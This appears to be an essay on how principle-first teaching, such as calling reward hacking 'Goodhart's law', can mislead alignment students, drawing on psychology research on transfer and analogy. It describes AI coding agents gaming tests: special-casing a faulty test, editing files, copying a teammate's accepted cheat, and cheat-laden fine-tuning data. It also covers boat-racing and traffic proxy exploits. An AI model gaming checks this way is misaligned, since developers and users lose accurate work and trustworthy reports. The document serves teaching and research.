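# Where general principles mislead in teaching AI alignment methods

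## What teaching a method as an instance of a principle involves

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its methods are young, and teachers often explain a method through an older, broader claim. A popular choice is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Teachers pair it with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. *Reward Hacking*, a page of an online primer about language models, presents Goodhart's law as the underlying principle, and one of its examples is an agent that learns to edit the tests when it is rewarded for passing them.

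Suppose a student has learned this, and then reads a transcript in which a coding model has to write a function that passes a set of tests. One test expects a wrong answer. The model writes code that computes the right answer in general but returns the wrong one for that test's input. The student sees a measure that became a target, and concludes that the score used in training must have been a poor stand-in for good code and that the developers should build a better reward model (the network that scores outputs during some kinds of training). The reasoning is sensible, but a better reward model may not address the cause at all.

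### Where a model's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a model that assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and the policy is the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A reward function gives each response a numerical score, $r(x,y)$. Training repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and changes the network's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, which pushes up the average of $r(x,y)$. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. A model in use may well have access to a test suite, but no reward function is changing its weights.

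Any rule that outputs a number can serve as the reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rule is itself a neural network. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, by having it predict the text of many good answers.
2. They collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses, and fit a reward model that predicts those choices.
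3. They run the reinforcement learning loop with the reward model's score as $r(x,y)$.

Coding models get much of their reward from tests. In the usual arrangement, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers give the model a software repository and a problem description, run a hidden test suite on its fix, and reward the model if the fix passes. Lambert treats this as a separate stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no rater or reward model. So the student may be proposing to improve a part that the training in question didn't include.

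The student's argument has a second gap, because the record shows what the model did but not how it came to do it. An online essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes two behaviors that share that name. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training, when the reward function gives a high score to behavior the developers did not want and training reinforces it. Diagnosing it requires knowing which reward function the model trained on. Task gaming is cheating on a task given in the model's instructions, whatever caused the tendency to cheat. The two often occur together, but a model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without gaming any task, and task gaming can have causes other than a flawed reward. The student saw task gaming and inferred misspecified-reward exploitation from it.

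How often a model games its tasks can change greatly without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat on it. Among agents who also read a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the first group worked alone, while the second belonged to teams whose shared record was still empty. A teammate's example had a larger effect. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports a similar effect from prompt wording. Under two loose prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than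 85% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

This evidence doesn't rule out the training reward as a cause. Something in training left these models ready to cheat when a sentence seems to permit it. Models also differ. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But a developer who has to stop the cheating this week would do well to check the prompt first.

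The cause can also lie in the training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces its subject with Goodhart's law, but its results show that the law alone gives little guidance about where to intervene. The researchers built an arithmetic puzzle that a model can pass either by solving it or by tampering with the files, and they rewarded the model for passing. Six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which roughly 1.2% happened to be cheats, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same exploitable reward. Several of them then cheated, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so in 96% of cases in the final evaluation.

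For that model, removing the cheats from the data beforehand kept cheating near zero and left it solving more puzzles than any other remedy the researchers tried. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked. Because changing the reward can help, the student's repair is only possibly wrong. But the penalty requires a detector for edited files, which no number of extra human comparisons would provide.

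Nearly every model in Gui's study searched for the finished solution when a problem was hard. Gui trained no models, but infers from this behavior that their training environments had leaked solutions. If so, the environments need fixing. A student who knows only the slogan has no way to choose among the four places to look: the prompt, the fine-tuning data, the check on the files and the training environment.

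### Principle-first teaching

In principle-first teaching, an instructor states a general principle and then presents a particular method or failure as an instance of it. The principle is meant to cover many methods or failures and to outlast any of them. Strictly, an instance meets all the principle's conditions, but a short lesson often has time to show only that the method or failure resembles an instance.

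The second week of an introductory course run by MAIA, the AI alignment group at MIT, is a clear example of teaching methods as instances of a principle. *Week 2* is titled "Outer Alignment", which is the problem of making the training objective match what developers actually want. Under that heading, MAIA puts specification gaming (a near synonym of reward hacking), RLHF as a partial remedy, and, among the recommended readings, Constitutional AI, in which a model guided by written principles supplies judgments that people would otherwise give. Fellows should come away able to explain the difference between intended goals and the proxies used in training, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what is wanted. MAIA is careful to tell fellows in the overview that better proxies help but do not fully solve the problem.

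*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) has a week called "Reward misspecification, RLHF, and deception", which connects the three topics in one argument. Developers used to train systems on simple proxies, and the systems learned to exploit them. Now developers train systems on the approval of human evaluators. Approval is still an imperfect proxy, since evaluators can be wrong or deceived, so further training may select for systems that deceive them better. The argument is good, and it takes a newcomer quickly from boat-racing games to language models. But it also leaves the impression that approval is the whole objective of a modern system, when it is at best part of a coding model's objective.

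Other instructors teach one method at a time. In spring 2026, the schedule for UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* went from behavior cloning (imitating demonstrations) to its limitations, then to reinforcement learning, reward hacking, and ways of inferring a reward from human behavior. It placed reward hacking two days after the lecture on how reward works.

Instructors seldom write down why they lead with principles, but the most obvious pressure visible in their course pages is that methods change. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) ran in spring and again in summer. The description of the outer alignment week is identical in both outlines, but the interpretability week changed within those few months. The summer outline keeps attribution graphs and linear probes, drops alignment auditing, and adds natural language autoencoders. Lambert writes that newer training methods are also "evolving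 far faster" than RLHF, so his book keeps to techniques and problems that have recurred.

Instructors also want to prepare students for systems that do not exist yet. The description of the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, says that a central challenge is reasoning about failures that may emerge as AI becomes more capable. A recipe for current systems is little help with that. A principle at least gives students somewhere to start, though experiments on learning are needed to show how well they apply it to unfamiliar cases.

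Explaining three methods with one principle also saves class time, which is scarce in short courses. MAIA's course lasts eight weeks and assigns no work outside the weekly meeting. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) went from the definition of the problem to governance in five days. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course in Japan that starts from the foundations of machine learning and has to reach alignment and agents.

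The headings are less settled than a printed syllabus suggests. In *About This Course* (2024), the instructor of a winter 2024 graduate course warned students that most of the topics had never been part of such a course and that the organization would be very experimental. Constitutional AI, for example, appears under outer alignment at MAIA, under red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) in the spring 2025 curriculum, and under alignment methods at Oxford, while the Fields Institute course treats feedback from AI as one of the stages of training a language model. MAIA places reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward, under inner alignment. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, places it beside reward hacking as a pitfall of reward design. These choices are all defensible, but each heading suggests a different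 fix, and a student who has seen only one heading will tend to try the fix it suggests.

### Five common pairings

Two of the pairings below depend on what happens inside a neural network, so they require the concept of activations. A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on the results, called activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly defines a component of a model as something that takes a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. In slightly simplified notation from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), layer $\ell$ is a function $f^{\ell}$, and the activations follow one another as $h_{\ell+1} = f^{\ell}(h_{\ell})$, starting from the input. After training, the network uses the same weights inside each $f^{\ell}$ to compute new activations for every input. *Understanding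 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Activations are much of the raw material for this study.

The five pairings are these:

- A reward hack is a case of Goodhart's law. That can be right when training on a flawed score produced the behavior, which the behavior alone does not reveal.
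- A reward model has learned human values. The fall 2026 description of UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) links learning from preferences and feedback to "human values and desires", whereas what a reward model fits is raters' choices between outputs.
- A latent of a sparse autoencoder is a feature of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and it takes further evidence to show that the first network itself represents or uses whatever the latent seems to track.
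- A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is a form of interpretability. Oxford puts interpretability and monitoring on the same day, but this kind of monitor reads the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, and never touches the activations.
- AI feedback is amplification. Both use AI to help judge AI. In AI feedback a model supplies the preference labels, while amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting a person split a question into parts and use AI assistants on the parts.

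### False statements, harmless simplifications and misleading ones

Every lesson leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. An omission does harm when it leads a student to predict or fix the wrong thing.

Some statements an instructor might make to a class are false. One is that a model cheats on tests run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, because cheating earns it a reward there. The model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations, as METR points out in a footnote quoted in the discussion of *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. METR thinks the model learned to cheat for reward in training and that the habit carried over. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the model's past that evidence could overturn.

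A simplification is harmless when what it leaves out doesn't mislead the student, as with "RLHF has three steps." Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and that developers have to restrain the optimization because the reward model is only a proxy. A student who knows neither point will still correctly predict that the finished model answers more the way raters prefer.

A misleading simplification is partly true, but a student who reasons carefully from it reaches a wrong prediction or a wrong fix. This happened to the student with the coding model, who reasoned from "Reward hacking is Goodhart's law."

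Each of the five pairings works for some questions and misleads on others that a student is likely to ask. The three-step account, for example, is fine for predicting tone, but it misleads once a student assumes that a coding model's reward must have come from the reward model in the second step, which is more or less what happened in the lesson. The failure is hard to catch in class because the student can state the principle correctly. The student in the lesson could have met MAIA's objective by explaining how a proxy differs from an intended goal, and would still have asked for a better reward model.

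## How examples and analogies mislead learners

Long before anyone taught AI alignment, psychologists were studying students who can state a principle and still misapply it. They call the general subject transfer, meaning whether people use what they learned in one setting when they meet a different one. Teaching principles first risks two kinds of error. Most of the classic experiments concern the first, in which learners fail to apply what they learned. A smaller body of work, mainly on medical students, describes the second, in which learners apply an idea too broadly.

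### Carrying a principle to a new case

The standard test is a puzzle from 1945. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumor, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once. Before trying the puzzle, participants read a story about a different problem with the same kind of solution. In the best-known story, a general must capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. He sends small groups down many roads, and they arrive together.

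Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give the typical results. About 10% of college students solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it after reading about the general, and about 75% solve it once the experimenter suggests using the story. Most of the students who read the story but failed before the suggestion had understood it well enough to apply it but hadn't thought of it.

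Alignment lessons usually tell students which principle applies to an example, as when a case of reward hacking appears under the heading "Goodhart's law". A good answer in class is therefore weak evidence that the student would choose the right principle for an unlabeled transcript. A wrong heading can also lead the student to the wrong principle.

*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested ways to help people use a single story to solve the tumor puzzle. Participants summarized the story, saw a diagram, or were told the principle that many smaller forces from different directions may work just as well when one large force can't be applied directly. None of this helped much, but adding a second story did. In one such story, a fire chief has neighbors surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once. People who described how two stories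 were alike often worked out the shared pattern, which psychologists call a schema. The better their description, the more likely they were to solve the puzzle.

Stating the principle helped once students had two stories. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 143 students read about both the general and the fire chief, and about half of them also read the principle at the end of each story. Of those who read it, 62% found the solution, compared with 40% of the rest. This result supports teaching principles, provided the examples come in pairs. A lesson that states Goodhart's law and shows one coding agent editing its tests more closely resembles the one-story version, where stating the principle did little.

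Students also have to compare the examples. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, randomly divided 77 students among four groups. Nine of the 19 who read two matching stories and described their similarities solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with three of the 19 who read and summarized the same stories without comparing them. Those groups are small, but Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that novices learning negotiation strategies also did markedly better after comparing two cases than after studying them separately.

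But the benefit disappeared in a second experiment, in which Catrambone and Holyoak had 97 students read two stories and then spend half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Some tried the puzzle straight afterwards, and others tried it a week later in a different room. Without a hint, 6% to 11% of each group solved it, about the same as people who read no story, and comparing the stories made no difference. With a hint, the totals rose to 65% after half an hour and 42% after a week. Later experiments did restore unprompted transfer after a week, but this took three stories, detailed questions about the parts that mattered, and a puzzle reworded to emphasize what it shared with the stories. A teacher can supply the extra example and the questions, but students will have to recognize real incidents without the help of rewording.

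### What brings an example to mind

Holyoak and Koh distinguish surface features, which play no causal role in the solution, from structural features, which do. The two problems have different targets, a fortress and a tumor, but this is a surface difference. If the doctor had only one source of rays, that would be a structural difference, because nothing could converge. Holyoak and Koh found that both kinds of similarity influence which earlier example people think of, but structural similarity matters more for whether people can use it.

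Surface similarity can help a great deal. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumor puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students had to work out how to mend the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Without any hint, 81% thought of using several weak lasers, compared with one of ten students whose textbooks didn't cover the puzzle. Holyoak and Koh attribute this to a laser being far more like an X-ray than an army is. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, likewise write that most remindings seem to depend largely on surface similarities, such as those between characters and settings.

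The example that comes to mind easily may be the wrong one. Holyoak and Koh cite an experiment in which superficial resemblances to real historical events influenced the solutions people proposed to invented political crises. An alignment student can be misled in the same way, since two transcripts of cheating can look nearly identical and still have different causes.

The tumor experiments could not have detected this kind of error, because converging forces were always the right answer. A participant who concluded that converging forces solve every problem would have had a perfect score. To measure over-generalization, a researcher needs problems that resemble the examples but that the principle does not solve.

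### A wrong explanation of heart failure

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) argue in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* that an analogy that helps a beginner often ends up being all the learner knows, even after more advanced teaching. *Knowledge Acquisition for Application* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1992) works through one such case, heart failure, in great detail.

A muscle fiber contains two kinds of overlapping filament, myosin and actin. Myosin filaments have tiny arms that grip the neighboring actin filaments, pull them inward, let go and grip again farther along. The force of a contraction depends on how many arms have actin within reach (anatomy) and how many are at work (activation, the chemistry that switches the muscle on and powers it). Teachers often compare the arms to a rowing crew.

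A failing heart pumps too weakly because its muscle is poorly activated, and it often enlarges in response. Many students instead think the enlargement causes the failure by stretching the muscle fibers until the myosin arms can no longer reach the actin. Of the 28 medical students whom Spiro and colleagues questioned, 18 gave this overstretching explanation: 7 of 14 in their first year and 11 of 14 in their second. With groups this small, the difference between the years could be chance, but the second-years did no better. The students' main textbook gave the correct account, and its chapter on heart failure didn't mention overstretching.

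Four beliefs lead to the mistake, and each sounds reasonable:

1. Anatomy explains why a fiber's force depends on its length. In the laboratory, a fiber from a frog's leg pulls weakly when it is short, strongly at middle lengths and weakly again when it is long. Lost overlap does explain the weakness at long lengths. At short lengths, however, the fiber partly switches itself off, and its force springs back if experimenters override the switch. The rowing crew supplies a false explanation here, because oars would tangle in a boat that was too short.
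2. Heart muscle behaves like leg muscle. Both have the same filaments and arms, so students assume that both weaken when stretched. But a heart fiber suffers damage or breaks before it reaches most of the lengths at which a leg fiber weakens. Its activation also varies, while leg muscle contracts at full activation.
3. A whole heart behaves like a single fiber. A heart that fills with more blood contracts harder, and the graph of this looks like the rising part of the fiber's graph. But a large change in volume requires only a small change in fiber length, and the extra force comes from activation.
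4. A heart that grows too big must therefore weaken as an overstretched fiber does.

The conclusion follows well enough from the other three beliefs. Each of those leaves out activation, which is the real cause.

One second-year student was clearly using the rowing crew analogy, picturing the arms as people rowing or pulling on a rope and reasoning that more stretching leaves fewer of them able to pull. But Spiro and colleagues write that no single factor leads to the misconception. They also blame the wish for one explanation instead of two, textbook graphs that show muscle only at full activation, and the fact that anatomy is easier to teach. Interviews can't separate these influences, so measuring the analogy's effect would require comparing these students with others who learned about muscle without it.

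The belief about heart and leg muscle is the one most like the pairings in alignment courses. Heart muscle is literally muscle, and students inferred shared behavior from the shared name. *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988) describes this as one form of the "reductive bias", a general tendency to strip out important complexity. In this form, learners treat members of a category uniformly even when they are highly diverse. The category "reward hack" also has highly diverse members.

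### Eight ways an analogy misleads

Spiro and colleagues identified eight ways analogies cause errors, drawing on open-ended discussions with medical students. They don't regard the list as complete, and one analogy can mislead in several ways at once.

- A prominent property differs, and its consequences carry over anyway. Teachers compare blood vessels to household pipes, which are rigid. In rigid pipes resistance is the only important thing that opposes the flow, so students reduce every kind of opposition in the flexible, pulsing circulation to resistance.
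- The familiar thing lacks something important. Household water has a steady pressure, so students forget the part of blood pressure that comes from accelerating the blood at each beat.
- Students add something that isn't there. They draw a falling section on the heart's volume curve because a leg fiber's length curve has one.
- Students copy a property that they hardly noticed. Since leg muscle always contracts at full activation, they ignore changes of activation in the heart.
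- The analogy describes appearances and leaves the cause blank. A failing heart looks like an overstretched balloon, so students suppose that stretching ruined it.
- The analogy is at the wrong scale. Small soap bubbles empty into larger ones, and teachers use this to show what does not happen between the air sacs of the lungs. The reason for the difference lies inside the bubble's thin wall, which the usual picture doesn't show.
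- A technical word brings its everyday meaning along. "Compliance" refers to the stretchiness of a vessel, but some students think it means that the vessel gives way to the blood, or obeys orders from the nervous system.
- A loose description has the wrong overtones. Teachers call the phase between the heart's contractions "run-off" or "drainage", so students imagine passive seepage, although the elastic arteries are still pushing the blood along.

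Alignment has its own supply of words like "compliance": "reward", "values" and "feature" all have everyday meanings that a newcomer brings to class.

The household pipes analogy shows that teachers can miss a misunderstanding if they only test whether students know the facts. Students knew that blood vessels are not rigid and would have said so if asked, but they still relied on conclusions that hold only for rigid pipes. Spiro and colleagues also mention a study of students who had just finished a cardiovascular unit, whose memory test scores did not correlate positively with deeper understanding or with performance on clinical tasks. Similarly, an alignment student can know that a model in use receives no reward and still explain everything it does as an attempt to get reward.

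Telling students about the limits of an analogy may not be enough. Spiro and colleagues report that misconceptions appeared even where teachers and textbooks stressed those limits, and that what students retained over time was the core of the analogy. This observation comes from their research program, not from a trial comparing warned and unwarned students. They still recommend explicit warnings about specific pitfalls, but doubt that even very detailed ones are sufficient alone. MAIA's caution about better proxies is an accurate warning of this kind, but it doesn't give a fellow any other idea to reason with when the principle no longer applies.

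### Correcting one analogy with another

Teachers still have reason to use analogies. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, by Donnelly and McDaniel, describes four experiments in which people were taught scientific concepts either literally or through an analogy, then took multiple-choice tests on basic details and on what the concepts imply. The first experiment used only text and the second added a video. The third compared a literal text and video with an analogy in text alone, and in the fourth, participants read only about a familiar domain. Participants consistently did better on basic questions after a literal presentation and better on inferential questions after an analogy. In the second experiment, which examined individual differences, this pattern was strongly characteristic of people new to science.

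This result probably differs from the heart-failure case, where students drew wrong inferences, because the two sets of questions differed. An analogy supports good inferences wherever the two things behave alike, so a test limited to those similarities will show only the benefit. The rowing-crew analogy does not hold for heart failure. Whether "AI feedback is amplification" is a good thing to tell a class depends on which questions the class will use it to answer.

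Spiro and colleagues propose keeping the first analogy and adding others, each chosen to correct a fault in the earlier ones. They first compare a muscle to a rowing crew, which shows the little arms and their back-and-forth motion. But a crew rows in one direction and a muscle pulls from both ends toward its middle, so they replace the single crew with two crews facing each other in the same boat. They then add a turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, because a muscle's arms grip something and pull it instead of slipping the way oars do through water. The turnbuckle also shows that the shortening has a limit, but it has no arms, so the student needs to remember the rowers as well.

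The next analogy is woven finger cuffs, the toy that tightens when the wearer pulls. They show that a muscle gets thinner as it stretches and can stretch only so far. The last analogy is a galley on which someone calls out which rowers should pull. This adds activation, which was missing from the students' account of heart failure. It still doesn't show how the rowers get their energy, and Spiro and colleagues admit that good analogies for that are hard to find.

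Students then need to know which analogy to use for which question. Spiro and colleagues suggest combining the analogies into one mental image, in which those that suit the current question stand out and the others fade. In 1988 they had not completed formal tests of this technique, but they reported that it worked well in informal use. In 1992 they reported that learners taught by the methods of cognitive flexibility theory showed better transfer than control groups who saw the same content in a conventional order. That theory recommends giving learners several representations of a concept and having them revisit the same cases from different directions, so the result supports the general approach more than it supports the muscle analogies in particular.

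A teacher could try the same thing with reward hacking. Goodhart's law prompts a student to ask what the training process measured. The principle that models imitate their training data prompts a second question, which is what data the model was trained on before reinforcement learning began. In the Countdown-Code experiments, the second question leads to the cause. The student could also compare that case with Vaid's agents, where the prompt mattered. This would combine the comparison that Gick and Holyoak found useful with the correction that Spiro and colleagues recommend, although these studies did not test the combination on alignment material.

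### What carries over to alignment

These studies mostly tested psychology and medical students, along with novices in science and negotiation. None measured error rates in an alignment class, so applying the results to one is an inference.

The best reason to expect similar errors in alignment is that it is ill-structured, like the subjects in which Spiro and colleagues found them. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues call a subject ill-structured when a typical case involves many concepts, which combine differently from case to case, even among cases with the same name. Cheating by coding models fits this description, because the most important factor varied between experiments. Spiro and colleagues also cite research that found equally stubborn misconceptions in physics, so the problem is not limited to medicine.

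This problem could be worse in alignment because some reward hacks really are cases of Goodhart's law. Students know that a muscle doesn't contain rowers, so they expect that comparison to break down somewhere. They have less reason to look for a mismatch when they are told that a particular hack is an instance of the law.

Mistakes may also be harder to correct in alignment. Teachers of medicine could compare a student's account of heart failure with a reliable textbook, even if some details of activation were unsettled. Alignment specialists still disagree about some of the pairings themselves, such as when a latent counts as a feature of the network. In those cases, a teacher can correct the student's reasoning but can't supply the final answer.

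How much a teacher should worry also depends on the students' plans. Spiro and colleagues accept simplification in introductory teaching, especially for people who will go no further in the subject, and warn that introducing complexity too early can confuse students. One principle and one memorable example may be enough for someone who takes an eight-week course out of curiosity, but the same lesson is riskier for someone who will later have to work out why a model cheated and what to change.

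## Deciding whether a method is an instance of a principle

Medical students carried conclusions from leg muscle to heart muscle partly because both are muscle. A teacher of alignment can guard against the same mistake by checking, before the lesson, how well an example fits its principle. The check has six steps:

1. Write the principle as roles and conditions. A role is a blank that something in each case has to fill, such as "the measure". A condition is a claim about whatever fills the roles, such as "the measure used to track the goal".
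2. Fill each role from the paper or post in which the researchers first described the method or failure.
3. Mark each condition as met, unmet or unknown.
4. Suppose that the principle applies, and derive a prediction and a repair from it.
5. Compare both with the evidence.
6. Choose a verdict: full instance, partial instance, analogy only, or no instance.

In a full instance, every condition holds and the evidence matches the prediction. In a partial instance, something fills every role, but at least one condition is unmet or unknown. A partial instance can still go into the lesson with a flag that briefly states where it departs from the principle. In an analogy, the roles match but the conditions don't literally hold. Comparing muscle to a rowing crew, for example, can suggest ideas about muscle, but each idea needs its own evidence. A method is "no instance" when a central condition fails,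 even if the outcome looks familiar.

### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Textbooks still use the example to teach reward hacking.

To apply the check, a teacher needs a more exact statement of Goodhart's law than the slogan. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This definition has three roles (a goal, a proxy, and a process that optimizes the proxy) and five conditions.

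| Condition | What OpenAI reported | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the measure in place of the goal | Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The measure was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. | Met |
| The measure and the goal agreed in ordinary play | The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. | Met, on thin evidence |
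| A process optimized the measure | Reinforcement learning trained the agent to score highly. | Met |
| The measure and the goal came apart | The boat circled in a lagoon instead of finishing, and on average scored 20% higher than human players. | Met |
| The optimization caused this | Circling earns a higher score than anyone can get by completing the course normally. | Met |

The mark for agreement in ordinary play is the weakest, because OpenAI assumed the agreement and did not report measuring it. The game's layout makes the assumption plausible, since a boat that races along the route will hit more targets than one that drifts. Among good players the agreement could be much weaker, because swerving toward a target takes time.

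There is better evidence that the score caused this behavior. An agent that had failed to learn the game would also miss the finish line, but its score would be low. This agent repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its circle to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored higher than it could have by finishing the race normally. Training on the score therefore favors circling in the lagoon over finishing the race.

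Retellings of the story show why a teacher should fill the roles from the original account. DeepMind (2020) and CeSIA both describe the points as reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. This difference affects how a student would try to fix the problem. DeepMind notes that shaping can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based", a form in which going around in a circle earns nothing overall. A student who has read that version might correct the shaping and expect the reward for finishing to take over, but OpenAI mentions no such reward. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for a textbook on value alignment, correctly describes the score as built into the game. It also makes the harmless mistake of calling CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's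 post shows a web game.

If Goodhart's law applies, an agent that is better at raising the score should be better at circling but no better at racing. The reported scores are consistent with this, although OpenAI didn't describe testing a stronger agent. The law also suggests replacing the score with something closer to the goal, or keeping the agent near the kind of play for which the score was a fair measure of the goal. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a reward from many similar games, but didn't report trying any of these on the boat.

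Stopping the lagoon's targets from reappearing might also work, and it wouldn't change the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts agents that game a training signal in one category and agents that break the intended constraints of their environment in another, but allows that its categories overlap somewhat. The boat could arguably fit in either category.

### A repair that researchers tested

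Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, went further with a similar failure. They simulated traffic in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The goal was a low total commute time, and the measure was average speed. Their definition of reward hacking compares the trained policy with a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which in this case was a model of ordinary human driving. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and $J(\pi,R)$ the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns over time. Reward hacking then has two conditions:

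- Under the base policy, $\tilde{R}$ and $R$ have a correlation $r > 0$.
- A policy optimized for $\tilde{R}$ earns less true reward than the base policy: $J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$.

Both conditions held. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, negative commute time, was about −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for the trained one.

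The definition also leads to a repair. If average speed is a good measure only for ordinary driving, the cars should stay close to ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the proxy reward during training, so that the cars aimed for a high value of

$$J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{D}$$

Here $D$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how far the trained policy departs from the base policy in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ grows rapidly when the cars do things that human drivers rarely do. With this penalty, the true reward reached about −1,150, which is better than ordinary driving. However, this used the value of $\lambda$ that gave the best true reward, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ that way. The result still makes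 learning from human players a sensible first thing to try on the boat.

The boat is a full instance of Goodhart's law, but a case in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is only a partial one. The paper adapts gridworlds, which are small simulated environments for studying safety, so that language models can act in them. Leading models earned high visible reward (the measure) while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives (the goal). But the models had no training on these tasks, so whether any process optimized the measure depends on what the models were doing when they chose their actions.

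Laidlaw and colleagues also give an example of "no instance". If a developer trains an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed, the true reward falls, as it did in the traffic simulation. But the reversed reward was never a good proxy, so no relationship between the two rewards broke down. The developer can fix this by correcting the sign.

### Explanation as unification

Philosophers of science disagree about whether fitting a case into a pattern explains it. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that it does if the pattern covers enough cases. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists can use the laws of mechanics to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman thought this derivation alone would add nothing to our understanding, because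 it replaces one brute fact with another. But the same laws also account for how gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets move and how objects fall, so people have to accept only one fact instead of many independent ones.

By this standard, a lesson that pairs Goodhart's law with only the boat example explains very little. Adding the traffic simulation helps, because students can then derive two strange behaviors from one claim. Listing both under the heading "reward hacking" would not help. Friedman points out that joining two laws with "and" explains neither, since anyone who accepts the combination must still accept two independent facts.

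Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. The roles and conditions in the check are a simplified version of these patterns. One example is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", with instructions that A must be a version of a gene and P a trait. Good explanations use a few such patterns to reach many conclusions, and the patterns have to be hard to satisfy. Kitcher also rules out using a pattern selectively. Someone who accepts an argument about the path of Mars has to accept the same argument about Venus. Likewise, a teacher who uses Goodhart's law to explain the boat has to accept it wherever its conditions hold, even where that is awkward for the lesson.

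Kitcher's best argument for starting with general patterns concerns the noble gases, such as neon, which do not form compounds with other elements. Someone could trace the complete causal history of every encounter between neon and another substance. Each history would include the fact that neon's outer electron shell is full, along with many other facts, but nothing would mark the full shell as the important one. Chemists know it is important because they have a general account of how atoms bond.

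The boat's history also includes many fires and collisions, so a student who looks only at that history might conclude that the agent steers badly. Comparing the boat with the traffic simulation shows the feature that matters, which is that in both cases the measure is highest for behavior that people hardly ever engage in.

### Explanation by mechanism

Mechanists, who explain a thing by describing its parts and what those parts do, reply that a pattern can fit a case perfectly without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* treats a 2000 paper by Machamer, Darden and Craver as a focal point of the movement.

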